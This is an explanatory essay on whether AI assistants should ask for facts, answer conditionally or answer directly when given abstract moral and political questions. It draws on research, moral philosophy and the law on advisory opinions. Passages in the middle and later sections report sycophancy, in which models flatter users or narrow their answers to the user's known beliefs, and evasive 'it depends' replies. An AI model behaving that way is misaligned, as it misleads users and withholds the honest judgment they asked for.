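# Whether AI assistants should seek concrete facts before answering abstract value questions

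## Abstract value questions and the ways an assistant can respond

Many of the moral and political questions people ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are abstract value questions, which are posed in general terms, without a particular person, time or situation. For example, someone might ask "Is it wrong to lie to a friend?" without describing the lie, the friend or the reason for lying, or "Should taxes on the wealthy rise?" without naming a country, a tax or a rate.

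An assistant could ask for the missing details first, answer for several possible situations, or answer the question as it stands. The right choice depends partly on what is missing, since the user can supply some details but not others, and partly on who is likely to be asking.

### Four kinds of reply

An assistant can ask a clarifying question, before or alongside its answer, to learn what the user means or what the situation is. It can give a conditional answer, of the form "if A, then X; if B, then Y", without first learning which condition holds. It can give a general answer, which responds to the question as asked with a principle or a judgment about the usual case. It can also give a survey of views, which sets out the main positions and the reasons for them without endorsing one.

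| Kind of reply | "Is it wrong to lie to a friend?" | "Should taxes on the wealthy rise?" |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | "Has something happened? If so, what was the lie about, and what was the reason for it?" | "Which country do you mean, and do you have a particular proposal in mind?" |
| Conditional answer | "If the lie keeps your friend out of serious danger, it can be right. If it only saves you from embarrassment, it's wrong." | "If the tax is hard to avoid and the money goes to something the country badly needs, yes. If a higher rate would bring in little, then only if you want a smaller wealth gap for its own sake." |
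| General answer | "Usually, yes. Friends rely on each other's word, and a lie exploits that." | "Yes, moderately. The people with the most can pay more with the least hardship." |
| Survey of views | "Some philosophers, following Kant, hold that every lie is wrong. Others judge a lie by its results, and others ask what loyalty requires." | "Supporters point to public services and to fairness. Opponents expect less investment, and some hold that people are entitled to what they earn." |

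"No, the wealthy already pay enough" would also be a general answer to the tax question. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gave a survey of views as its example of a good reply to that question. OpenAI replaced that version in October 2026.

An assistant can combine these four kinds of response, for example by stating a principle and then asking what happened. A bare "it depends" is not one of the four, because it leaves out both the conditions and what follows from them. It is often an evasion, meaning a reply that looks responsive but leaves unanswered a question the assistant could have answered.

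By default, language models have mostly answered ambiguous questions without asking for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. The models typically answered more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked clarifying questions most often, but in at most about 5% of the ambiguous cases. Yet when asked whether a question was ambiguous, many of the models correctly flagged 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. They seem to detect ambiguity without acting on it, but they also flagged many clear questions, so part of this apparent detection may be a tendency to call any question ambiguous. The questions were trivia and the newest model was GPT-4.1, so the figures are at best a rough guide to how a current assistant treats a moral question.

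### What the user has left out

An abstract value question may lack clear definitions, facts about the asker's situation, facts about the world or the policy, or agreement on values.

The words in a value question can be ambiguous. "Lie" might cover only flat falsehoods, or also a misleading truth, or a silence that lets a friend go on believing something untrue. "Wrong" might mean forbidden or merely regrettable. In the tax question, "the wealthy" might be people with high incomes or people with large fortunes (a retired farmer may own valuable land and earn very little). Su and Cardie sort ambiguity into six types, two of which apply here. Semantic ambiguity arises when the language allows several readings, and scope ambiguity when a question could be about a broad thing or some narrower part of it. For example, "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could call for a continent, a front or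 a single battle. People often traced a question's ambiguity to its scope, and the models did so much less. If that carries over to value questions, a model may fail to notice that "the wealthy" could be the top tenth of earners or the top thousandth. Asking works here because the user knows which meaning they had in mind, but an assistant can often save them the trouble by saying which meaning it has assumed.

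Facts about the asker's own situation matter most for the lie question. *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that asks about such facts. The paper opens with the same example, in which lying to a friend is wrong in general but may be acceptable if the liar means to protect the friend's life. The general verdict is a defeasible judgment, which means that it holds in the ordinary case but further facts can overturn it. The fact that the lie would save a life is decisive because knowing it would change the right answer for the assistant to give.

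Most facts are not decisive. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of offering someone a cup of coffee. "Who did you offer it to?" is worth asking, because the answer might be a colleague or a toddler, while "When did you offer it?" hardly matters. Their system turns this difference into a score:

1. It takes a candidate question and generates two possible answers, one that strengthens the default moral judgment and one that weakens it.
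2. It adds each answer to the original situation and passes both versions to Delphi, an AI model that assigns probabilities to the verdicts "bad", "ok" and "good".
3. It measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities lie, using a standard measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A larger gap earns the question a higher score.

The method is a neat way to calculate whether a fact would change the answer, but it depends on Delphi's judgment. A fact with a high score would change Delphi's verdict but might not change the correct one.

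What to ask isn't obvious to people either. To train the system, Pyatkin and colleagues showed each of 6,425 short situations to five people, who each wrote one clarifying question. More than one person wrote exactly the same question in only 10% of the situations. Some of the variety was just wording. For "tipping people decently", three of the five asked in some form about the quality of the service, but another asked whether the tipper could afford it.

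The tax question mostly lacks facts about the world and the policy. The user can help a little by naming the country or the proposal, since the answer may depend on whether the rate is rising from 20% or 60%, and whether the money would pay for hospitals or a war. But the user probably doesn't know how much money the rise would bring in, or how many wealthy people would move abroad or rearrange their affairs to avoid it. Instead of asking, the assistant has to look these things up, estimate them, or make its answer conditional on them. Where specialists disagree about the effects, even a diligent search will leave it with a range of estimates.

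Two people who agree on every fact about a tax could still disagree about whether to support it, because one would accept slower growth to narrow the gap between rich and poor and the other thinks people have a right to keep what they earn. They could also know everything about a lie and disagree about whether kindness excused it. Clarifying questions won't resolve these disagreements. The user can state their values, and the assistant can work out what follows from them, but this won't produce agreement with people who hold other values or show that the user's values are right.

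*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) objects that Pyatkin and colleagues' approach, which teaches models to ask questions in morally unclear situations, leaves open which values the models should reflect. One proposed solution is to have a model adjust to each user's values, but this risks sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. If an assistant learns that a user resents taxes and then tells them that taxes should fall, it may only be repeating the user's opinion.

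### One wording, different askers

The same words can come from people who need different things. A student writing an essay on honesty wants the arguments and would be baffled to be asked "What did you lie about?" A voter comparing two candidates' tax plans wants to know what the plans would do. Someone who lied to a friend may be wondering whether to confess, and a statement of principle could leave out the one fact that matters. Others are only curious about what the assistant will say.

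Usage data suggest that people do use assistants for a mix of purposes, and that the mix shifts over the year. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a panel study of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations between July 2025 and June 2026, found that questions about schoolwork climbed in late August and fell by half over the winter break, while political questions followed the news. Requests for personal advice are also common. About 6% of one million conversations with Claude sought advice about the user's own life, according to a 2026 analysis by Claude's developer, Anthropic, reported in the University of Michigan's *People Are Asking AI Models for Life Advice. Is That Prudent?* Ethics was one of the nine topics into which Anthropic sorted these conversations, but health, work, relationships and money made up more than three-quarters of them. The ethics category probably understates how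 often people bring moral problems to Claude, because Anthropic sorted each conversation by its most prominent topic, and a lie to a friend could easily count as a relationship question. These figures don't show how many of the people who type "Is it wrong to lie to a friend?" have just lied to one, which would be the most useful number here.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, recommends imagining that 1,000 users have sent the same message and choosing the reply as a policy for all of them. Suppose that 900 are students or idly curious and 100 feel guilty about a lie they told. Opening with questions about the user's private life would then inconvenience 900 people to help 100. That might still be worthwhile if the 100 would benefit greatly, and a general answer that ends by inviting details might serve both groups fairly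 well. If the proportions were reversed, a short essay on honesty would fail most of the users. The assistant often has more to go on than the single message, since the user may have mentioned an essay or a quarrel earlier in the conversation. It can also ask about the user's purpose instead of their situation. "Why do you ask?" would distinguish the student from the person who lied yesterday, without presuming that anyone has lied.

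Even a full account of the situation doesn't guarantee a verdict. Ayad and Mitra (2026), in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, gave four models 690 simulated messages in which someone describes a conflict with another person and asks for a judgment, for example "Was I wrong?" None of the models refused. Three of them more often offered perspectives without saying who was in the wrong, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit judgment about 65% of the time. Some reticence was reasonable, since Ayad and Mitra modelled the messages on disputes that had divided the readers of an online forum. But the messages already described what had happened, so the three models' reticence was not due to the lack of detail in an abstract question like "Is it wrong to lie to a friend?"

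### Where the policies part

Courts face a similar choice. US federal courts decline to give advisory opinions, which are answers to legal questions put to a court outside any actual dispute. As FindLaw's *What Are Advisory Opinions?* explains, the Supreme Court has held that such opinions are ruled out by Article III of the US Constitution, which confines federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". When President George Washington asked the Court how the country could best stay neutral during hostilities between England and France, Chief Justice John Jay replied that the Court had no power to help, according to UMKC's *Constitutional Limitations on the Judicial Power*. Congress later authorized certain plaintiffs to sue the United States so that the courts could determine whether some federal laws were valid. The Supreme Court struck down that act in *Muskrat v. United States* (1911)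 because it saw the suits as thinly veiled attempts to get advisory opinions, according to vLex's *Advisory Opinion*. Various other legal systems do use advisory opinions, as DocMcKee's *Advisory Opinions* notes. So a federal judge waits for a real dispute and the facts that come with it, while some judges elsewhere will answer the general question. Whether the federal courts' reasons for waiting apply to an AI assistant, whose answers bind nobody, is debatable.

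An assistant could make a policy of asking for details first, answering conditionally, or answering the general question as asked. The case for each depends on four disputed points. The first is whether people judge particular cases better than general ones, or whether vivid details mislead them as often as they help. The second is whether AI models judge better with details, since an assistant that doesn't has little reason to request them. The third is how much time and effort a question takes from the user. The fourth is the value of information, which is how much learning a fact is expected to improve the answer, before subtracting the time and effort of learning it. A fact that could not change or sharpen the answer has no value in this sense.

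The remaining disagreement is over whether asking respects the user, steers the user or evades the question. Asking "What was the lie about?" can show that the assistant takes the user's circumstances seriously. It can also push the user towards seeing a question of principle as a personal problem, or delay an answer the assistant could have given at once. And it can become paternalistic, overriding or managing someone's choice for their own supposed good, as when a person who wanted a plain answer about lying must first explain their friendship.

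## The case for asking about the situation first

Someone who has just lied to a friend, and asks an assistant whether lying to friends is wrong, probably wants to know about their own lie. The main argument for asking questions first starts from this kind of user:

1. Most moral generalizations have exceptions.
2. Whether an act is an exception depends on facts about the act.
3. The person asking often knows those facts, and the assistant doesn't.
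4. An assistant that answers without the facts may therefore give that person the wrong answer.

Apart from Kant, few philosophers would deny that "lying is wrong" has exceptions, but they disagree about how to state them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes two proposals. Richard Holton thinks moral principles contain a hidden clause: if an act is a lie, *and that's it*, then it is wrong. "That's it" means that no other moral principle takes over, given the facts. Mark Lance and Margaret Little think that lying is wrong under normal conditions. Conditions are abnormal when a murderer at the door asks where your friend is, but also when you and your friend are playing a game in which deception is part of the fun. The lie in the game doesn't need a weightier duty to excuse it, because the rule against lying has lost its point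 there. The purpose of a clarifying question is to find out whether another principle takes over, on Holton's proposal, or whether conditions are normal, on Lance and Little's.

Some generalizations have no realistic exceptions, so there is no need to ask about the situation. In their instructions to people recruited to write clarifying questions, Pyatkin and colleagues gave "trying to poison your child" as an example of a situation where hardly any answer could change the verdict.

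The second premise is also fairly safe. Most moral philosophers accept that two acts can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way. If one lie is wrong and another isn't, something else about the two lies must explain why. The assistant needs those facts, though they may not be enough to settle the question, because people may still disagree about which differences matter.

The third premise is the weakest, because users may not have the facts an assistant would ask for. A student writing about honesty has no particular lie in mind, and someone who asks about taxes rarely knows how much a higher rate would raise. Even a user who lied to a friend can report only what they said and why, but perhaps not what the friend already suspected.

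The conclusion also doesn't by itself justify asking first, because an assistant could instead list the main exceptions and let the user work out whether one applies. Advocates of asking first have to show that hearing about the case achieves something that a list would not. It may do so because the facts that matter are too varied to list in advance, an idea that two schools of moral philosophy give some support.

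### Reasoning from settled cases

*Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (Beauchamp, 1994) describes casuistry as a method of moral reasoning that starts with cases whose verdicts are settled and compares their central features with those of the case in question. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived the method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). They held that moral understanding lies mainly in recognizing clear examples of, say, cruelty or lying, which even a small child can judge.

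Suppose a user asks whether it was wrong to tell a friend that the friend's dull novel was good. Lying to keep a surprise party secret is clearly fine, and lying to a friend about an investment that will cost them their savings is clearly wrong. The lie about the novel looks like a harmless kindness if the friend writes for pleasure, but more like the lie about the investment if the friend is about to quit their job to write full time. The assistant needs to know the friend's plans before it can tell which case the lie more closely resembles.

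Toulmin's confidence in cases came partly from his work in the mid-1970s with a US national commission on the ethics of experiments on human subjects. Toulmin (1982) recalls in *Equity and Principles* that five of the commission's eleven members were scientists and the rest were lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists. Onlookers expected deadlock, but the commissioners came close to agreement on almost everything, even on details such as consent procedures for research on five-year-olds, as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones. They diverged only over which principles justified their recommendations, with the Catholics appealing to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones. Toulmin concluded that they were surer of their particular judgments than of the principles that supposedly supported them.

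This precedent is attractive for an assistant because its users also hold very different principles. If people of different faiths and philosophies tend to agree about cases, then an assistant that asks about the specific case might give answers that more of its users can accept. But the evidence is one participant's account of one commission. Gaffney, in a 1990 review of *The Abuse of Casuistry*, objected that Jonsen and Toulmin gave no reason to believe the commissioners' consensus was correct. The commissioners also had some success with principles. Beauchamp notes that the Commission, which Congress had told to look for basic principles, eventually set out three: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Whether people in general judge better about cases than about principles is a question for psychological experiments.

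Casuistry helps much less with the tax question. Gaffney thought it suited personal dilemmas better than "macro-ethics", meaning questions about large social arrangements, which voters face at every election. Such questions can't be divided into sets of similar cases that anyone can quickly grasp, so people have to reason from broad principles. Toulmin drew a related distinction between an ethics of intimacy, in which discretion matters most, and an ethics of strangers, in which rules matter most. Lying to a friend falls under the first and taxation under the second. But he wanted more discretion in the ethics of strangers too. He describes a disabled woman who ran a telephone answering service from her bed because her benefits didn't cover rent and food. When the local office found out, it cut her benefits and demanded some of the money back, and she later killed herself. A reporter said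 there should be a rule to prevent such things, whereas Toulmin thought officials needed room to bend the existing rules. His argument supports having officials look at the facts of each claimant's case, but it doesn't show that an assistant should question a voter about their circumstances before discussing tax rates.

### Particularism and the reply from principles

Jonathan Dancy's moral particularism is more radical than casuistry. W. D. Ross held in 1930 that some features of an act always count for or against it, although something weightier may override them. If being a lie is such a feature, even a lie that saves a friend's life has something against it. Dancy denies that a feature must count the same way every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a funny remark. Its humour may be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all. A receptive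 audience enables the humour to count in the remark's favour, offensiveness can cancel that reason, and an unduly sombre mood can strengthen it. Similarly, in a game of bluff, the fact that a statement is a lie may not count against it and may even count in its favour, since the players came to bluff.

Dancy calls this claim holism about reasons, and argues from it that moral thought doesn't depend on a supply of principles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* adds another motive, which is that a long line of brilliant philosophers has failed to find widely accepted principles.

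Particularism, the view that no set of principles covers all cases, would fill the gap in the argument for asking. If it is true, no list of conditions covers all cases either, so the assistant has to hear about the one at hand. But it is then hard to see how the assistant could know what to ask. Dancy once described the virtuous person as having a "contentless ability" to tell what matters when it matters, which gives little guidance on what to ask. The assistant could ask "What happened?", but this leaves the user to decide which facts are worth mentioning.

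Defenders of principles have several replies. Sean McKeever, Michael Ridge and Pekka Väyrynen argue that holism doesn't entail particularism, because reasons might vary with context in regular ways that a principle could state. On their reading, Kant thought that making someone happy counts in an act's favour only when the happiness, and the way of getting it, are consistent with the moral law. The value of happiness then depends on context, but a principle states how. Dancy answered that if holism is true, any such principles would be "cosmic accidents". Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that some features seem to count the same way everywhere. It is hard to think of a case in which causing an animal to suffer doesn't count against an act. Brad Hooker worries about what we would lose by giving up principles. Trust seems an obvious candidate, since a friend who decided afresh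 each time whether to tell you the truth would be hard to rely on.

McKeever and Ridge also argue that people can judge new situations reliably only if a limited number of considerations matter and a limited number of other facts can cancel or enable them. Critics reply that McKeever and Ridge expect too much of practical wisdom, which may well fail in completely new circumstances. Beauchamp makes the more modest claim that people can keep adding detail to principles as conflicts come up. For example, a doctor who also does research owes care to present patients and knowledge to future ones. One way to reconcile these duties is to let the doctor enrol their own patients in research only after telling them about both roles and any conflict of interest. "Don't lie to your friends" could similarly become "don't lie to your friends unless they have agreed to the pretence or the truth would put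 them in serious danger".

Each clause added to a principle gives the assistant something to ask about, such as whether the friend was in on it or whether anyone was in danger. Particularism offers no such guidance. But the assistant could just as well include the clauses in its answer, and the more completely its principles cover the exceptions, the less it needs to ask. The argument for asking is therefore strongest when principles are good enough to suggest questions but too incomplete to make the user's answers unnecessary.

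### Asking for the rest of the story

The psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings both noticed that some people respond to a made-up moral dilemma by asking for more information. In the best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz can't afford a drug that would save his dying wife, and the druggist won't lower the price or wait for the money. People are asked what Heinz should do.

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg divided moral development into six stages, with appeals to universal principles of justice at the top. According to Lancaster University, he based the stages on a study of 84 boys that lasted more than 20 years, and he held that women rarely passed beyond the lower ones. Gilligan, in *In a Different Voice* (1982), argued that he had mistaken a different way of reasoning for an immature one. She described women who, when given a hypothetical dilemma, asked for missing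 information about the characters and their surroundings or supplied it themselves. Noddings, in *Caring* (1984), likewise wrote that women often ask for more information to make such a dilemma more like a real situation.

The claims about women and men became highly controversial, and Gilligan later revised her theory to better reflect all genders, according to EBSCO's *Women's psychology according to Carol Gilligan*. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman separates these claims from the part she considers philosophically important, the role of contextual detail in moral reasoning. That role doesn't depend on the reasoner's gender, since anyone could reasonably wonder whether Heinz's wife wants the drug, or who would look after her if he went to prison.

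But Heinz doesn't exist, so an interviewer who is asked for more facts about him can only refuse to answer or make something up. Many users who ask abstract value questions are in the same position, and would have to invent a lie and a friend if the assistant asked for details. Asking for details, the habit that Gilligan and Noddings defended, is most useful when there is a real situation behind the question.

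### Why courts wait for a case

US federal courts refuse to give advisory opinions, which looks like a precedent for asking first. Lawyers have defended the refusal by arguing that facts sharpen judgment, that opposing parties test each other's claims, and that judges shouldn't make policy.

Felix Frankfurter, a law professor who later joined the Supreme Court, based much of his argument in "A Note on Advisory Opinions" (1924) on the need for facts. He objected to "every tendency to deal with constitutional questions abstractly" (quoted by vLex) because he thought it led to sterile conclusions that had little to do with reality. His point applies well to a user who has told a lie, since the motive and the stakes might change the answer. It applies differently to a question about taxes, because the facts Frankfurter thought judges needed included the conditions behind a law, and a user usually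 can't supply the equivalent.

In *The Nature, Use and Effect of Reference Cases in Canadian Constitutional Law*, Rubin identifies rival litigants and an actual set of facts as two marks of a concrete case. Each litigant has a reason to expose what the other leaves out. But when an assistant asks a user about a quarrel with a friend, the facts it gets are untested because the friend isn't there to object.

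The worry about policy mostly concerns the division of power. In *Muskrat*, Justice William Day wrote that ruling on the suits would require the Court to give "opinions in the nature of advice concerning legislative action", a function the Constitution had never given it. An assistant holds no office and has no such limits, but if it told millions of people that taxes should rise, it might still have more political influence than its developer wants. Asking users which country they live in would not reduce that influence, so the worry better supports giving a survey of views than asking a clarifying question.

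Frankfurter also called advisory opinions "ghosts that slay", because a court's advice could kill a bill before anyone saw how it worked. Law & Liberty's *Advisory Opinions Will Save Everyone's Time* calls this picture static because it ignores how lawmakers respond to the advice, for instance by redrafting the bill. A user who gets a discouraging answer can respond even more easily, by adding a fact and asking again. Law & Liberty's *Debating Advisory Capacity for Courts* discusses another objection, that judges who give an opinion without concrete facts may be biased when a real case arrives. An assistant might also stick to its first answer, though it can withdraw a mistake in its next message. Supporters of advisory opinions reply that an early ruling can spare society the harm of an unconstitutional law, and that courts usually give one in months, while a lawsuit can take years. Someone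 who must decide tonight whether to lie would also benefit from a prompt answer.

The history also weakens the analogy. *Advisory Opinions and the Problem of Legal Authority* uses archives to show that judges in England and British India also turned against advisory opinions in the second half of the eighteenth century, amid anxiety about the authority of judge-made law. If so, courts refused partly to protect their own standing, which is no reason for an assistant to hold back an answer. Frankfurter's point about facts still stands, but it supports asking only when the user has facts to give.

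### Training a model to choose the question

An assistant that decides to ask still has to choose a question. ClarifyDelphi, which Pyatkin and colleagues presented in 2023, was an early attempt to teach a model to do this. It is now mainly of historical interest, since the model that wrote its questions had only 770 million parameters, but it based a training method on the argument from defeasible judgments.

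The question writer first learned from the human-written questions, then went through thousands of rounds of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase its reward. The reward was the score described earlier, the gap between Delphi's verdicts after a strengthening and a weakening answer. A second model generated these answers. For "It's bad to be a snitch" and the question "Why would being a snitch be beneficial?", one weakening answer was that it would save someone's life. A filter removed answers that contradicted the situation or added nothing to it, and another model merged each remaining answer with the original situation into a single phrase for Delphi to judge. After training, the question writer no longer needed generated answers, because a real user could reply.

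A simplified example with two verdicts, acceptable and unacceptable, shows how the reward works. Suppose the assistant considers asking "Why did you lie?" If the answer is "to save my friend's life", the judge gives a 90% probability that the lie was acceptable. If the answer is "to get my friend's money", it gives 5%. The assistant could also ask "What day was it?", but the judge gives 40% whatever the answer.

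The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the uncertainty of the averaged judgment minus the average uncertainty of the two separate judgments. The average of 90% and 5% is 47.5%, which is close to a coin toss and has an uncertainty of 0.998 bits. The separate judgments have uncertainties of 0.469 and 0.286 bits, or 0.378 on average. The divergence is therefore about 0.62 bits, out of a maximum of 1. For "What day was it?" the two judgments are identical, so the divergence is zero.

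The measure treats the two imagined answers as equally likely. Suppose instead that 99 in 100 users who ask about a lie wanted their friend's money and one wanted to save a life. Weighting the same calculation by these odds cuts the score from 0.62 bits to about 0.03, but ClarifyDelphi would still give the question its full reward. The reward shows how much an answer could matter, but deciding whether to ask at all also requires an estimate of how often that happens.

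Pyatkin and colleagues tested the system on 500 situations. Crowdworkers first rated its questions for grammar, relevance and informativeness. The researchers dropped any question that at least two crowdworkers gave the lowest rating for relevance or informativeness. For each remaining question, crowdworkers judged the situation, then said whether they could think of an answer that would strengthen their judgment and one that would weaken it.

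| How the system chose its question | Both kinds of answer | Weakening answer | Strengthening answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClarifyDelphi | 44% | 47% | 73% |
| Always asked a "why" question | 37% | 41% | 60% |
| Wrote several questions and picked the one that most split Delphi's verdict | 35% | 37% | 64% |
| Imitated the human questions, with no reinforcement learning | 34% | 37% | 54% |

ClarifyDelphi did best, but crowdworkers could think of a weakening answer to fewer than half of its questions. Always asking "why" came fairly close, which fits the idea that motives matter a lot in everyday morality. Relying on a model's own judgment to choose the question is risky, as the third method shows. Its imagined answers flipped Delphi's verdict 33% of the time, compared with 25% for ClarifyDelphi, yet people found its questions less useful. All the crowdworkers were in the United States, and they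 rated questions about other people's situations. The evaluation didn't measure whether users who answered the questions got better advice.

Pyatkin and colleagues also found that the first two questions could generally bring out the context most central to a moral decision. They capped conversations at three turns because the questions became repetitive after that.

### Noticing what is missing

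*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) treats recognizing missing information as one of five parts of moral competence, along with identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, explaining why they matter and reaching an overall judgment. A model that gives a verdict however little it knows could do well on a standard test but still be a bad adviser. Whether a language model can have moral competence at all is disputed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that current models lack it if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. But a model could presumably list the facts an adviser would need without having concern for others.

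Kilov and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short stories about moral dilemmas and a set of questions covering the five parts. Members of the public answered the same questions, and the researchers picked the best human response to each story. Several hundred other people then chose the better response from each pair they were shown, on each of the five parts.

The first experiment used 12 published dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma. Four of the six models beat the human responses at identifying further relevant information, and the other two did about as well. The advantage was small. Based on its score, DeepSeek's model, the best on this part, would win about 55% of comparisons with the human responses.

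Published dilemmas contain few irrelevant details, so the second experiment used 12 new stories with such details mixed in. In one, a pregnant teacher called Priya is leaving a friend's house after a fishing trip, with a dog barking nearby, when she sees the friend's daughter, who has only just got her licence, speed round a corner. Priya must decide whether to tell her friend. This time only Gemini 1.5 Flash beat the human responses at identifying missing information. Three models did worse than the humans at picking out what mattered in the story, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses would have beaten human ones only about 41% of the time. Professional philosophers, added for this experiment, did no better than the public on any of the five parts.

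The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and people may have been reacting partly to their writing style. A more basic limitation is that the prompt instructed every model to mention other information that might be relevant. The experiments therefore tested whether models can name missing facts on request, not whether they would stop to ask for them. Su and Cardie found a similar split with trivia questions.

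The research organization Forethought found the same problem in AI advice. Its *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (April 2026) compares answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the answers its author hoped for. The models often launched into a detailed analysis when they lacked the context to make it useful. In one scenario, an OpenAI executive about to meet several teams that all want more computing power asks how to divide it. The author thought the models got lost in the teams' plans instead of asking about the executive's constraints or questioning the process. This is thin evidence, because the author spent only a couple of days on the project, both wrote the ideal answers and judged the real ones, and calls the conclusions very tentative.

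The note also proposes wording for the documents in which AI companies describe how their models should behave. Under this wording, clarifying questions will often be important before the assistant gives advice, but it should make a recommendation if the user wants one and it has enough context. The ideal replies in the note's sample conversations don't always ask before offering ideas. When a product manager with an "itch" to do something else asks for options, the ideal reply describes four and then asks what is behind the itch. The ideal reply to the executive offers some thoughts and asks whether the format of the meeting can change. Once the executive says there is no time for that, the assistant recommends a meaningful increase for the team working on AI alignment.

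All the users in Forethought's examples describe a decision they face or are helping someone else make. The question "Is it wrong to lie to a friend?" doesn't mention a decision, so the assistant would first have to find out whether there is one. The guidance fits much better if the user adds "I'm seeing her tonight and I don't know what to say."

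## The case for a conditional answer

Someone who asks whether it's wrong to lie to a friend may not want to describe the lie to a chatbot. A conditional answer lets them keep it private, because they can work out for themselves which condition applies. They get a useful answer in the first reply, learn which facts matter and why, and can apply the same conditions to other lies. Even a student who has no lie in mind and is writing an essay on honesty can use the answer, because the essay has to discuss exceptions to the rule.

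Asking can also distort the reply, because what the assistant learns may make it sycophantic. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' open-ended answers with the claims people made in real discussions, and found that the models covered fewer views when given the user's beliefs. This is a reason not to ask for a user's opinions, but less clearly a reason not to ask for facts such as what the lie was about.

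In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small model to reply in a similar form, listing the possible readings of an ambiguous question with an answer to each. On questions about short passages, the model scored 83.0% for closeness to the reference answers, compared with 75.1% for a system that could ask clarifying questions over several turns. The two systems used different underlying models, so the format may not explain the whole gap. The questions were also ambiguous in a simpler way than moral questions are. For example, "What other state ruled it?" could refer to any of several periods.

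### Building an answer to the lie question

The assistant can start by listing facts that might matter, some of which are suggested by research on lying. In *Community standards of deception*, the behavioural scientist Emma Levine found that people tend to approve of a lie when it prevents unnecessary harm, roughly when the truth would hurt someone without helping them in the long run. In one of the experiments, as described by Chicago Booth, the business school where Levine works, a manager knows that an employee will lose their job within the month, and the employee drops in on a Friday to ask for news. Just under 23% of participants thought it would be acceptable for the manager to lie, compared with 52% when the employee was getting married the next day.

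The list should also include whom the lie serves. *Are liars ethical* (2014) found that people judged those who lied to benefit others to be more moral than those who told the truth. Popular approval is a reasonable guide to which facts are worth considering, though it doesn't make a lie right. The assistant might also add how long the friendship has lasted and whether the lie was spoken or sent by text.

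It then has to pick out the decisive facts. One way is to take a lie that seems acceptable, such as telling a friend at a party that she looks good, and change one detail at a time:

- If she asks at home, where she could still change her clothes, she is better off with the truth.
- If the speaker flatters her only to get a favour, the compliment becomes manipulative.
- If the truth wouldn't bother her, there is no reason to lie.
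- If they have been friends for two years instead of ten, nothing changes. The same goes for sending the compliment by text.

The three facts that remain are whether it is too late to act on the truth, whether the lie is for the friend's sake, and whether the truth would hurt.

The assistant should next rank the possibilities by how likely they are and how much is at stake. A lie that saves a friend's life is rare, and few people need help to see that it's justified, so the answer can cover it in half a sentence or leave it out. Keeping quiet about a danger is probably uncommon too, but it deserves more space because people can persuade themselves that it's kind, and the friend may be seriously harmed.

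The usual case should come first, because many people will read no further. For lying, the usual verdict is that it's wrong, and even the exceptions have a cost. Levine notes that a lie which spares someone unnecessary harm can make them trust your kindness more, but that every lie makes them less likely to believe your words. The finished answer might read:

"Lying to a friend is usually wrong because it gives them less reason to believe you. It can be all right if you're doing it for their sake, the truth would hurt, and it's too late for them to do anything about it. If they're in danger and don't know it, it's better to tell them, even if it's painful."

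### Keeping the number of branches down

Each independent yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible cases, so three facts give 8 cases and five give 32. At 25 words a case, that makes 200 words for three facts and 800 for five, which is far too much for a one-line question.

The answer above uses three facts but needs only a rule and one exception, plus a warning about danger, because seven of the eight combinations of those facts lead to the same verdict. The lie is acceptable only if it's for the friend's sake, the truth would hurt, and it's too late to act. The other seven kinds of lie aren't equally bad, but someone deciding whether to lie doesn't need them ranked.

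This shortcut often works. If each exception settles the matter by itself, each new one adds only a sentence to the answer, whereas it would double the size of a full table of cases. The shortcut fails when the facts interact so much that most combinations need their own verdict. It is then better for the assistant to ask about one or two facts before answering. Saparina and Lapata allowed their model at most five readings of a question and suggested that clarifying questions may suit cases with more. In two of their datasets, ambiguous questions had only 2.2 or 2.3 answers on average, but moral questions may have more.

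Models may also give conditional answers to questions that don't need them. When a question about a passage had a single correct answer, Saparina and Lapata's model usually included it, but only about 41% of the answers it gave were correct, partly because it added unnecessary readings. An assistant that did this would answer "Is it wrong to poison my friend?" with a list of conditions.

### Branching on facts and branching on values

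A conditional answer can depend on facts or on the user's values. A user can check a factual condition, such as "if the lie hides a danger", by thinking about the situation. A value condition, such as "if you put honesty above kindness", requires them to decide what they care about, which may be what they wanted help with. The assistant also commits itself to less with a value condition, because it may only be working out what a particular value implies. With a factual condition, it gives its own moral judgment of the case described.

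The tax question needs value conditions, because facts alone don't settle it. An assistant might write:

"If you think people have a right to nearly everything they earn, the answer is no, whatever the money would pay for. If you care most about the poorest people, the answer is yes, provided the tax raises a worthwhile amount and the government spends it on them. If you think great fortunes give their owners too much political power, a tax that shrinks those fortunes could be worth having even if it raises little."

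The values determine which facts matter. Revenue is irrelevant to the first view, essential to the second and secondary to the third. If the answer starts with the values, the user can see which facts to look up, or the assistant can look them up for the user.

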